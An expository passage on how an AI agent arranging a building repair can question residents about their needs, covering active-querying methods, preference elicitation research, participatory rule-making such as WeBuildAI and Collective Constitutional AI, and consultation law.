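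An agent can apply a protective rule without knowing anything about the individual. "Never leave a home with a dependent person in it without water" protects a baby and a man in a coma equally well. But it also applies to people who would prefer an exception, such as the father who would happily skip a bath to avoid having strangers carry a tank into his kitchen. When a relative is available, the agent can use the rule as a minimum and ask the relative about everything above it.

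Future people can't answer either, and they have no relatives who know them. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democratic procedures are for agents, and that not everyone with interests is an agent. It therefore recommends focusing less on who takes part and more on limiting what anyone may do, which is a reason to use protective rules. Wales has also appointed a proxy, the Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions. The commissioner can argue for future people, but they can't correct any misunderstanding of what they want.

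Tännsjö claims in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now at all, so leaving them out doesn't breach the all-affected principle. One argument for a view like this is that today's choices change which people are later born, so those people can't complain that a different choice would have been better for them. This argument hardly applies to a landlord choosing pipes, because most of the people who will rent these flats in 20 years are already alive. They will want clean water, and a building standard can protect them without anyone knowing who they are.

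Animals can't answer questions, but they can show some of what they want. In *Frustrations of Fur-Farmed Mink* (2001), Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough let mink push weighted doors to reach different extras, and the mink worked hardest for a pool they could swim in. Such tests show how an animal ranks things it has tried, but not how it would react to something new. If an agent needs to know how a cat would react to a plumber's first visit, the obvious proxy to ask is the cat's owner.

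If the plumber finds a bird's nest in the vent he wants to use, nobody can speak for the birds with much confidence. Instead, the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 protects them by making it an offence in Britain to intentionally destroy a wild bird's nest while it is in use. For most species, though, the Act doesn't forbid drilling so loudly next to the nest that the parents leave.

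## Choosing questions, respondents and a stopping point

Even when the agent can reach every flat, it can ask only a few questions in its letter before people stop reading. It could ask which day suits them, whether anyone needs running water for medical care, or how they would like to hear about delays. Active querying means choosing what to ask, and whom, based on how useful the answer is likely to be given what the agent already knows. Researchers measure that usefulness in at least three ways, and these measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders.

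### Expected decision value

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, turned the value of information into a procedure for interviewing patients. Their patients were pregnant women deciding whether to have a test for Down's syndrome. The test raises the risk of miscarriage, and women weigh the two outcomes differently. The procedure has five steps:

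1. Start with a probability distribution over what the woman might want, estimated from other women's answers.
2. Find the best plan given that distribution.
3. Draw many possible sets of preferences from the distribution, and average how much worse the plan is than the best plan for each set. If this expected loss is below a threshold, stop and recommend the plan.
4. Otherwise, work out the best plan after each possible answer to each question, and ask the question with the largest expected gain.
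5. Update the distribution with her answer and return to step 2.

In each question, she chose between a particular outcome for sure and a gamble, such as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The percentage could take any value, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question always uses a percentage at which two plans tie, so the computer has only a short list to check.

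They tested the procedure on preferences that 51 women had stated for an earlier study, using a computer to look up the answers instead of interviewing anyone. The model had 108 outcomes. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the procedure asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst was 0.28. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the worst loss to 0.087.

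The procedure looks only one question ahead, and *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example where this fails. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones, but the system has no information about which two. The right decision is worth about 0.95 to her, and a safe alternative about 0.75. A single answer can at best narrow the six possible pairs to two, and guessing between two pairs is worth about 0.73, so the system would still choose the safe alternative. Every question therefore scores zero, and the system asks none. Yet two or three questions would identify the pair and gain about 0.20, before subtracting 0.02 for each question. An agent that considers the 40 flats one by one makes the same mistake.

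Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole sequence of questions before asking the first. This takes much more computation, and his approximate version sometimes looped or asked pointless questions. He tested it only in simulations.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whatever the agent will do with it.

1. Measure the current uncertainty as *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possibilities. The unit is the bit.
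2. For each question, work out what *H* would be after each possible answer.
3. Average these values by the probability of each answer, subtract the result from the current *H*, and ask the question with the largest difference.

A question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of information if people always answer correctly. The question about medical care carries only about 0.08 bits, because the agent is already 99% sure of the answer: −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08.

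| Question | Bits per household | Value per household |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two days suits you? (The day is already fixed) | 1 | 0 |
| Would you rather get updates by text or email? | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Does anyone need running water for medical care? | 0.08 | Up to 29 |

An agent that ranked these questions by bits of information would put the medical one last and leave it out of a letter with room for only two questions.

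De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, make the same point with a recruiter, who can get one bit from asking whether a candidate would relocate and also one bit from asking whether she prefers coffee to tea. They also point out that decision value requires a decision, and an open-ended interview may not lead to one. Information gain could suit an agent getting to know residents at the start of a long tenancy, before it knows which repairs will come up. For the shut-off, the agent has a short list of things it might do differently, so it should use decision value.

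### Worst-case regret

The third score starts from the lowest and highest value that each outcome could have for the person, as in Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. It doesn't need a probability for every possible preference.

1. For each plan, find the largest regret that these ranges allow.
2. Pick the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Stop if that regret is acceptable.
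3. For each question, repeat the calculation as if she had answered yes and then as if she had answered no.
4. Ask the question that reduces the regret most, narrow the ranges and start again.

A question's two answers usually reduce regret by different amounts, so step 4 needs a way to combine those amounts into one score. Wang and Boutilier compare three ways. Scoring a question by its less helpful answer can stall the process, because every question may have one answer that doesn't reduce regret. Taking a plain average can also stall it, by repeatedly choosing a question whose helpful answer is already impossible. Weighting each answer by its probability avoids this and did considerably better in their tests, though it requires some probabilities, which the regret approach otherwise avoids.

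The first kind of stall would happen with the shut-off. If at most two households need water for medical care, hiring the building-wide supply gives the smallest worst-case regret before asking, 1,200. A yes from flat 12 would lower this to 1,100, but a no would leave it unchanged, so the question scores zero when judged by its less helpful answer. Weighting the reduction of 100 by the 1% chance of a yes gives a score of 1, which is less than the interruption cost of 2. Neither rule would therefore support asking only flat 12.

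### Robots that ask easier questions

Much of the work on active querying comes from robotics, where engineers find it hard to write down how a robot should move. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia had a robot show people two possible movements and ask which they preferred. The robot models a person's score for each movement as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and estimates the weights from the person's answers. It picks the pair of movements whose comparison should rule out as many candidate weights as possible, a method called volume removal.

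*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this method gives the highest possible score to two identical movements, because the robot can't predict which one the person will pick. In practice, the search usually settles on two slightly different movements, but the person may still find it nearly impossible to choose between them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot with a top speed of 10 metres per second asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1.

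They used information gain instead, which they write as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

Information gain = *H*(answer) − average *H*(answer, given the person's preferences)

The first term is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer, and the second is high when the person would find it hard to choose. For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are high, so they nearly cancel. The best questions are therefore ones that the person can answer easily but the robot can't predict.

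Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they could answer "about equal", so the agent's letter should probably let residents tick "either is fine".

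### Questions written by language models

A robot of this kind chooses from questions with a fixed form. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas had GPT-4 write its own questions, which they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Depending on the condition, the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. Participants answered for about five minutes on subjects such as which articles they like and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model then predicted their judgments on new cases. Its predictions were often better than those based on instructions the participants had written or examples they had labelled, and participants said answering took less effort. Some also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought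 of.

GPT-4 chose these questions without calculating how informative they were. Kunal Handa and colleagues added that calculation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024). In their system, OPEN, a language model lists the features that might matter, a statistical method picks the most informative comparison, and the language model puts it into words. In a study with real users, OPEN did better than either component alone.

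Later tests have relied more on simulated people. *BED-LLM* (2025), by Deepro Choudhury and colleagues, scores a language model's candidate questions by information gain. It did much better than prompting the model to ask good questions, both in twenty questions and in learning film preferences, but language models played the users. A language model also played the user in most of the 2026 tests of REVOIR, which scores questions by decision value. Simulated users are inexpensive and can answer many questions, but researchers specify their preferences in advance, whereas residents may not have formed any yet.

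De Lima and Yang tested whether models agree on what is worth asking about. They had 11 open-weights models, mostly small ones, judge whether each of 142 short arguments was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics, for a total of 10,082 judgments per model. Most pairs of models had correlations between 0.20 and 0.60, and one model's correlations with the others were only 0.09 to 0.22. When the topic was opposing collectivism, three models scored an argument about multi-party government at 0.97 or higher, while all three Qwen models scored it at or near zero.

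An owner who switched to a cheaper model might therefore unintentionally change which residents' problems the agent finds. A language model is useful for suggesting needs that nobody put on the list, such as a home aquarium or a baby's bottles. The agent should then score the model's suggestions against the actual repair options.

### Choosing whom to ask

People also differ in how much their answers tell the agent. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model a system that can either act or pay to question one of several "teachers". A teacher prefers option *i* to option *j* with probability

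P(*i* over *j*) = exp(*βU*(*i*)) / [exp(*βU*(*i*)) + exp(*βU*(*j*))]

Here *U* is how good each option really is, and *β* is the teacher's reliability. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high *β* she almost always picks the better option. The system plans ahead by weighing what it might learn from each teacher against what she charges and what it could earn by acting now.

A less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one. Suppose one option is better than another by either 1 or 3 units. A very reliable teacher (*β* = 50) picks the better option practically every time either way, so her choices show which option is better but not by how much. A less reliable teacher (*β* = 1) picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. If the system asks her often enough, it can estimate the difference from how often she picks the worse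 option.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a program that recommends conferences to a student after asking professors which kinds of paper are relevant. Across 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the program scored higher when it chose which professor to ask than when it was assigned one at random. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method that chooses both the question and the teacher who answers it, allowing for teachers who are reliable on some subjects but not on others. In its experiments, this worked better than choosing only one of the two.

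Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers have the same underlying preferences and differ only in how well they report them. This is reasonable for professors judging relevance, but not for residents. If 39 households say a morning shut-off is fine and one says it would be a disaster, a system built on this assumption would treat that one household as unreliable.

Reliability and effort are still good criteria for questions of fact. The caretaker is probably the best person to ask whether the stairwell valve works. He may also know about some medical needs, and talking to him once takes less effort than sending 40 letters. But suppose he knows about only half of those needs. If he says nobody in a flat needs water, the chance of need falls from 1% to about 0.5%, which still leaves an expected harm of 25. The agent should write to the household anyway, so his answer hasn't saved a letter,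 and he may have discussed a neighbour's illness without her permission.

### Questions about side effects

An agent can also ask for permission instead of asking about preferences. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that has to turn off a switch on the other side of a room, with doors, boxes and a carpet in the way. The user hasn't said whether it may walk on the carpet or move the boxes. The robot may change only what she has explicitly permitted, but it can ask her one question about which other changes are allowed. It picks the question that leaves the smallest worst-case regret.

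Suppose the plumber can save 200 by going through the bathroom, or 300 by blocking a neighbour's gate and running a pipe through the bicycle store. The second plan needs permission for both the gate and the store. If the agent asks only about the bathroom and the resident refuses, it may still miss a saving of 300. If it asks about the gate and the store and either answer is no, it can miss at most 200. Minimising worst-case regret therefore means asking about the gate and the store. Expected decision value could favour asking about the bathroom instead. For example, if the resident is 95% likely to agree and the other two permissions are only 50% likely to both be granted, the expected saving is 0.95 × 200 = 190 from asking about the bathroom and 0.5 × 300 = 150 from asking about the gate and the store.

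A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where no plan is known to be safe yet. Its algorithm tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If every remaining plan needs the gate and the neighbour says no, the agent can stop asking because no safe plan exists.

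In all this work, the robot asks its principal, the user, about her own carpet and boxes. For the repair, the agent must send each question to the person whose permission it needs, so one question in the model may become several messages to people who have no interest in the repair.

### Treating an answer as evidence

A tick in a box is evidence about a household, and the agent should update on it as it would on any other evidence. Let *π* be the chance of medical need before the answer, *s* the chance that a household in need says yes, and *f* the chance that a household without one says yes. Bayes' rule gives

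P(need, given yes) = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

With *π* = 1%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 1%, a yes raises the chance of need to about 48%, because false yeses from the many households without a need are about as common as true yeses from the few with one. The agent should still order a supply, because ordering is worthwhile at any chance above 2%. A no lowers the chance of need to about 0.1%. Errors also reduce the information in the answer from 0.08 bits to about 0.05.

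The agent can estimate *s* and *f* by having someone visit a few randomly chosen households and compare what the residents say with what they ticked. Because few households have a medical need, it would need results from many buildings to learn much about *s*.

The wording of a question can cause errors in the answers. In a 1941 article, the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid such speeches. More residents will probably agree to a water shutoff if the agent asks "You can manage without water for six hours, can't you?" than if it asks "Would six hours without water cause a problem for anyone in your home?" The agent could test two neutral wordings by sending each to a random half of the residents in several buildings and comparing the answers.

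People may also work out a preference only when someone asks for it. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a big win. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that a person's answers vary with how questions are asked and even with their order. Answers are least reliable when two options are almost equally good. The procedure Chajewska and colleagues used mostly avoided such cases, especially with its first question.

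The agent should therefore ask about facts before it asks for ratings. A resident who has never thought about shut-offs can still say when her son needs his bath. If she rates the inconvenience at 7 out of 10, she might say 4 after a day's thought, so the agent should give the rating little weight and let her change it.

### When to stop

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its information gain, and stop when even the best question scores below zero. They prove that this is the best time to stop. Information has diminishing returns, so if no question's gain outweighs its penalty now, no later series of questions will be worth asking either. In their simulations, the rule ended questioning close to the best point, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found the same with simulated users. Neither test measured the burden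 a question places on a real person. To set the penalty, someone also has to decide how many minutes of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

The proof doesn't apply to decision value, as Boutilier's ring of outcomes shows. Before an agent stops because no single question is worth asking, it should check whether a group of questions is. It can skip this check if even perfect information would not justify asking one more question.

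Suppose a household has ticked no. At a 0.1% chance of need, the expected harm is still about 5. A second question costs 2 and, if its errors are independent of the first question's, reduces the expected total of harm and supply costs to about 1.6. The second question is worth about 3.5, which is more than it costs, so the agent should ask it. After a second no, the expected harm is about 0.5. A third question would cost more than that, so the agent should stop.

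The second question should approach the subject differently, for instance by listing equipment that uses water. A resident who didn't think of her dialysis machine as "medical care" would probably give the same answer if the first question were repeated. Including both questions in the original letter also spares the household a second interruption.

### When people have a reason to mislead

Besides making slips and misunderstanding questions, residents may give wrong answers on purpose. They have a reason to exaggerate when their answers decide who gets a free water supply or whose evening the repair disrupts. Others may hide a real need because they don't want the landlord to know they are ill. Boutilier mentions in closing that users might want to conceal their preferences from a system that serves its own interests, and residents could easily see the owner's agent this way.

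The table shows the value of asking everyone if the agent supplies each household that says yes, before subtracting 80 for the interruptions.

| How people answer | Yes from a household in need | Yes from a household without a need | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 100% | 0% | 1,160 |
| With occasional slips | 90% | 1% | 924 |
| Many exaggerate | 90% | 20% | 172 |
| Many hide a need | 50% | 1% | 140 |

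Asking more questions helps correct slips. If the errors are independent, a second yes raises the chance that the need is real from 48% to about 99%. More questions hardly help with exaggeration, because someone who falsely claimed a need in order to get free water will claim it again. If one household in five exaggerates, the chance that the need is real is 4.3% after the first yes and still about 4% after the second.

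Here the agent does better to change what people gain by their answers, and it could do this by offering a supply that connects only to medical equipment, which is useless to someone who just wants a shower. If this reduced false claims from 20% to 2%, the value of asking would rise from 172 to about 885. Demanding a doctor's letter might reduce false claims as much, but expected harm would rise by about 200 for every 10% of people with a real need who were discouraged from asking for help. Patients would bear that harm, while the owner would keep the savings.

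A simple vote between two slots gives residents no reason to lie, since nobody can make her vote count for more than one. But it treats a mild preference the same as an urgent need. If the agent instead adds up how much people say each slot would inconvenience them, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more options, any rule based on people's rankings sometimes rewards a false ranking, unless one person decides everything or some options can never win.

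Economists have a way to discourage exaggeration when people can pay. Suppose the other residents together lose 60 if the shut-off moves to the evening. A resident whose answer changes the outcome has to pay that 60. If the evening is worth only 20 to her, exaggerating would gain her 20 but cost her 60. If it is worth 80, she can say so and still come out ahead. But a poor resident may be unable to pay for something she badly needs, and most tenants would find it outrageous to be charged for the timing of the owner's repair. The agent should settle medical needs first, without payments, and then hold a simple vote on the remaining slots.

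Reminders won't help if a resident is hiding what she needs because she fears her illness will count against her when the lease comes up for renewal. She might answer honestly if she could tell the hire firm directly, and the firm told the owner only how many supplies to pay for.

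## Asking groups in advance through participatory methods

The six-hour shut-off is one large job, so a letter to every flat makes sense. Most of what the agent arranges in a year will be smaller, such as alarm tests, an hour of drilling or a short spell without hot water. Suppose there are 50 such jobs, and knowing a household's preferred timing for one would spare it 0.5 units of inconvenience on average. A question imposes a burden of 2 units, so the agent should never ask, and each household bears 25 units of inconvenience from bad timing over the year.

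A 15-minute conversation about all 50 jobs would cost each household 5, if its time is worth 20 an hour. If the resulting rule avoided 60% of the loss, each household would save 15, for a net gain of 10, or 400 for the whole building. The savings would exceed the cost of the conversation after 17 jobs.

A standing rule is one that affected people settle in advance for a class of actions, so that the agent can apply it without asking again. It also helps when there is no time to ask, such as when a pipe bursts at three in the morning. It helps too when the agent can reach people only as a group. The agent can't write to everyone who will walk past scaffolding on the pavement, but it can ask a local organisation of blind people how wide a gap to leave.

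For the flats, residents might agree on something like this:

| Job | What the agent may do under the rule | When it must still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling in the stairwell | Book it from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays, with two days' notice | A household has said that someone works nights or is seriously ill |
| Water off for up to two hours | Book it in the same hours, with three days' notice | A household has said that it can't manage, or has never answered |
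| Water off for longer | Collect quotes and suggest times | Every flat, every time |
| A plumber enters a flat | Suggest a time | Every time, except in an emergency |
| A burst pipe | Shut off the water and phone the households known to need it | As soon as the leak has stopped, if the water will stay off |

The agent can draft the rule from last year's jobs, but residents must be able to change the draft and add kinds of work that the owner left out. They can settle the hours by a simple vote and tell the agent about medical needs in private. They should also define an emergency, for instance as a water leak or a risk of injury, because otherwise the owner will decide what counts as one while the plumber is waiting.

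### How a food charity's stakeholders built an allocation rule

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation, such as a food pantry, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so this can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less.

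The researchers recruited participants through the charity's mailing list. They ended up with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. Building the rule took five steps:

1. The researchers picked eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the number of weeks since its last donation.
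2. Each participant chose between two invented recipients 40 to 50 times. A program then fitted a weight to each factor, so that a recipient's score for that participant was the weighted sum of its factors.
3. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor.
4. Fifteen participants compared their two models on 50 new choices and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked the rule they had written.
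5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. With *m* recipients, a model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. The dispatcher saw the 12 recipients with the most points and made the final choice.

The models are still inferences about what people would choose. For the 14 participants with complete results, the fitted models matched an average of 83% of the new choices and the written rules 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. But these participants had seen their models, tested them and chosen which one would vote for them. One man chose his written rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over the fitted model, which matched 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case decisions.

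People's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, and more to travel time when she compared recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. An agent that drafts a standing rule should therefore show residents specific cases as well as the general wording. Someone may agree that "short shut-offs are fine on weekdays" and change her mind when she sees that the rule covers the first morning of her exams.

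The process also corrected staff members, who had assumed for years that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether she had mostly been hearing from the people who complained.

#### What changed in the simulated allocation

Lee and colleagues ran the combined rule on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and compared it with what dispatchers had done.

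| | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got the least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These results come from a simulation that included only some of the practical limits dispatchers face. The researchers planned to try the rule in the field later. They did not compare it with a rule written by staff alone. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so much of the drop in inequality might come from no longer relying on which recipients a dispatcher remembers. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' views mattered, since random choice would not favour those areas.

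Lee and colleagues asked most of the affected groups, but not the people who eat the food. They explain that these people usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations answered on their behalf. All but one participant thought that groups should have different voting weights, and on average they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff and 24% to recipient organisations. Since only three staff members took part, each counted as much as five recipient organisations.

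Participation also takes work, and Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that developers can benefit from this work without recognising it or paying for it. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this criticism by paying $10 an hour for four or five sessions, though only 15 of the 23 participants finished all the individual sessions. The owner of the flats could take 5 off each household's next bill for the 15-minute conversation, at a total cost of 200.

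People have less reason to exaggerate their preferences about a rule than about a single decision. Lee and colleagues point out that each participant's model affects many decisions that nobody can foresee, so lying is unlikely to help. Similarly, residents who vote on drilling hours don't know whose wall will need work next. But a resident who works nights still has a reason to exaggerate, because she knows she will always gain from a later start.

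### A public constitution for a language model

A language model may affect thousands or millions of people, too many to build a voting model with each of them in five sessions. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead asked a sample of the general public. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI. They used Constitutional AI, a training method that teaches a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles.

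The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.

A plain majority vote could have let a large group impose its principles on a smaller one. To prevent this, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

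Group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of group A and 20% of group B agree with a statement. Group A was nearly twice as large, so about 69% of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and statements needed about 0.72 to be included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is fair because a minority too small to form its own group has almost no effect on the score.

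About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and performed about as well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles, and they left it to the model to resolve conflicts between them.

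The organisers made many of the choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's list also had 95. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because they couldn't train the model to do that. They published the data and their calculations, so critics can check what a different cut-off would have produced, but not what people who never took part would have said. The researchers had screened out anyone who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family. These people can still be affected, for instance when an employer uses a model to sort their job applications.

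In 2024, Anthropic reported acting on part of this research by adding a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. For the much longer constitution of 2026, ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions help from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Anthropic also says publishing the text lets people give useful feedback, but commenting on a finished document gives them less power than voting on what goes into it.

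### What the public said about AI agents

Two recent projects asked people about agents directly. The Collective Intelligence Project questioned more than 1,000 people in several regions of the world for the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, described in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask before they act in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if asking makes them slower. Among people who use AI for work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake. The post gives little detail about how the organisation chose its participants.

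The Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025 gave people more time and information. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed the subject in small groups. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks, and were more open to medical or financial ones if the agent needed approval before finalising anything. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they preferred this to having agents infer it automatically from their location or language.

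These answers support asking, but most come from people who imagine themselves as the agent's user. According to Meta, the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. If someone wants her own agent to check with her before spending her money, we still don't know whether she wants her landlord's agent to write to her about every repair.

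Other forums by the same lab come closer to asking affected people. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 forum in which 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado discussed rules for algorithms that help make decisions about people. In a separate forum with Meta, participants considered who should decide where people may wear AI glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Anyone in a café could be recorded by someone else's glasses, so participants could answer as bystanders as well as buyers.

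Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the Industry-Wide Forum. The lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, says the public would discuss questions that the AI industry is considering. That choice made the answers more likely to be usable by companies, but it also gave companies influence over which topics were left out. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance, which helps with slanted wording but not with missing topics. Cohere and Meta welcomed the results without naming any product they would change, and Meta's page, last updated in March 2026, doesn't name one either. They may have made unannounced changes, but participants have no way to tell.

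Critics have long objected to consultation that gives people no power. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder and placed consultation among the token ones, because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that powerful organisations can co-opt participation, and ask who should benefit from it. They also note that staying away can be a way of taking part, so an owner who counts absent residents as satisfied could miss a boycott.

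In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues distinguish between consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the process. They reviewed research papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that most projects only consulted or included people. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can cause participation fatigue.

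Consultation can be useful even without a binding vote. The charity's staff learned something about their volunteers without one. But the owner should say beforehand which decisions are open, and afterwards what changed and why. For the drilling hours, she could also commit in writing to follow the residents' choice for a year.

### A majority cannot consent for one resident

Suppose 40 households vote 38 to 2 for a rule that lets plumbers into any flat with 24 hours' notice. The two that voted against it haven't given permission, and the other 38 had no authority to give it for them. A score like group-aware consensus wouldn't protect those two. If the households form two groups of 20, with one opponent in each, the score is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, well above the cut-off for the public constitution.

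The two households have to accept a majority decision about when the water goes off, since one pipe supplies everyone. Each household can decide for itself whether to let the plumber in, because the plumber can go through one bathroom and stay out of another. Even if a large majority chooses the morning slot, the agent still has to find water for the patient on dialysis.

The 38 votes also give less permission than they appear to. A resident may support the rule as a policy for the building and still expect a phone call before anyone enters her own flat. The agent could offer her a separate form to allow entry for certain kinds of repair, with the option to withdraw permission at any time. If residents own the building together, they may have accepted a right of entry for repairs when they bought their flats. Their permission would then come from what each of them signed, and a later vote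 couldn't extend it to other purposes.

### Legal duties to consult

European law gives people affected by AI a limited right to be heard. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to assess the impact of data processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Where appropriate, the organisation must also seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives (Article 35(9)). Under the official guidelines, it should record its reasons if it doesn't ask, or if it goes ahead against the views it hears.

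A company whose agent keeps health information about tenants in thousands of flats probably needs such an assessment. But the duty concerns the use of data, so the company could meet it by asking tenants how long it may keep their medical details, without asking them when to turn off the water. The company also doesn't have to consult a visiting carer who isn't in its records, even though the shut-off may ruin her morning's work.

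The EU's AI Act requires little consultation with affected people. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 27 will require public bodies, private providers of public services, and some users of AI in credit and insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, but they don't have to consult them. Recital 96, which explains the article but isn't binding, says only that they "could involve" representatives of those groups. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed requiring most deployers to involve such representatives as far as possible, but the final law left this out. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty doesn't include consulting them. An agent that schedules repairs is unlikely to count as high-risk.

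Older housing law can be stricter. Under section 20 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985, a landlord in England who wants to charge any leaseholder more than £250 for building works must normally consult first. If she doesn't, she can usually recover no more than £250 from each leaseholder. The duty protects leaseholders who pay for the works, so it doesn't help a subtenant who only loses her water.

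English courts have also developed standards for public authorities that consult. The authority must ask while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously consider what they say. A private landlord usually has no such obligation, but an agent drafting a standing rule could follow the same standards with little effort.

### When a standing rule lapses

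Residents agree to a rule on the basis of certain facts, and those facts change. The rule should therefore say when it stops applying:

- The job falls outside it. If a two-hour shut-off is likely to take four, the agent must ask every flat, and it may not split the job into two shut-offs of two hours to avoid this.
- The number of jobs grows. Residents who accepted drilling on weekdays probably didn't expect it every weekday. They could set a limit of, for example, six days a month, after which the agent needs a new agreement.
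- New people move in. The agent should show them the rule and ask about their needs before relying on it for their flat. If eight of the 40 flats change hands each year, about a quarter will have new occupants after 15 months, which seems a good time for a new vote.
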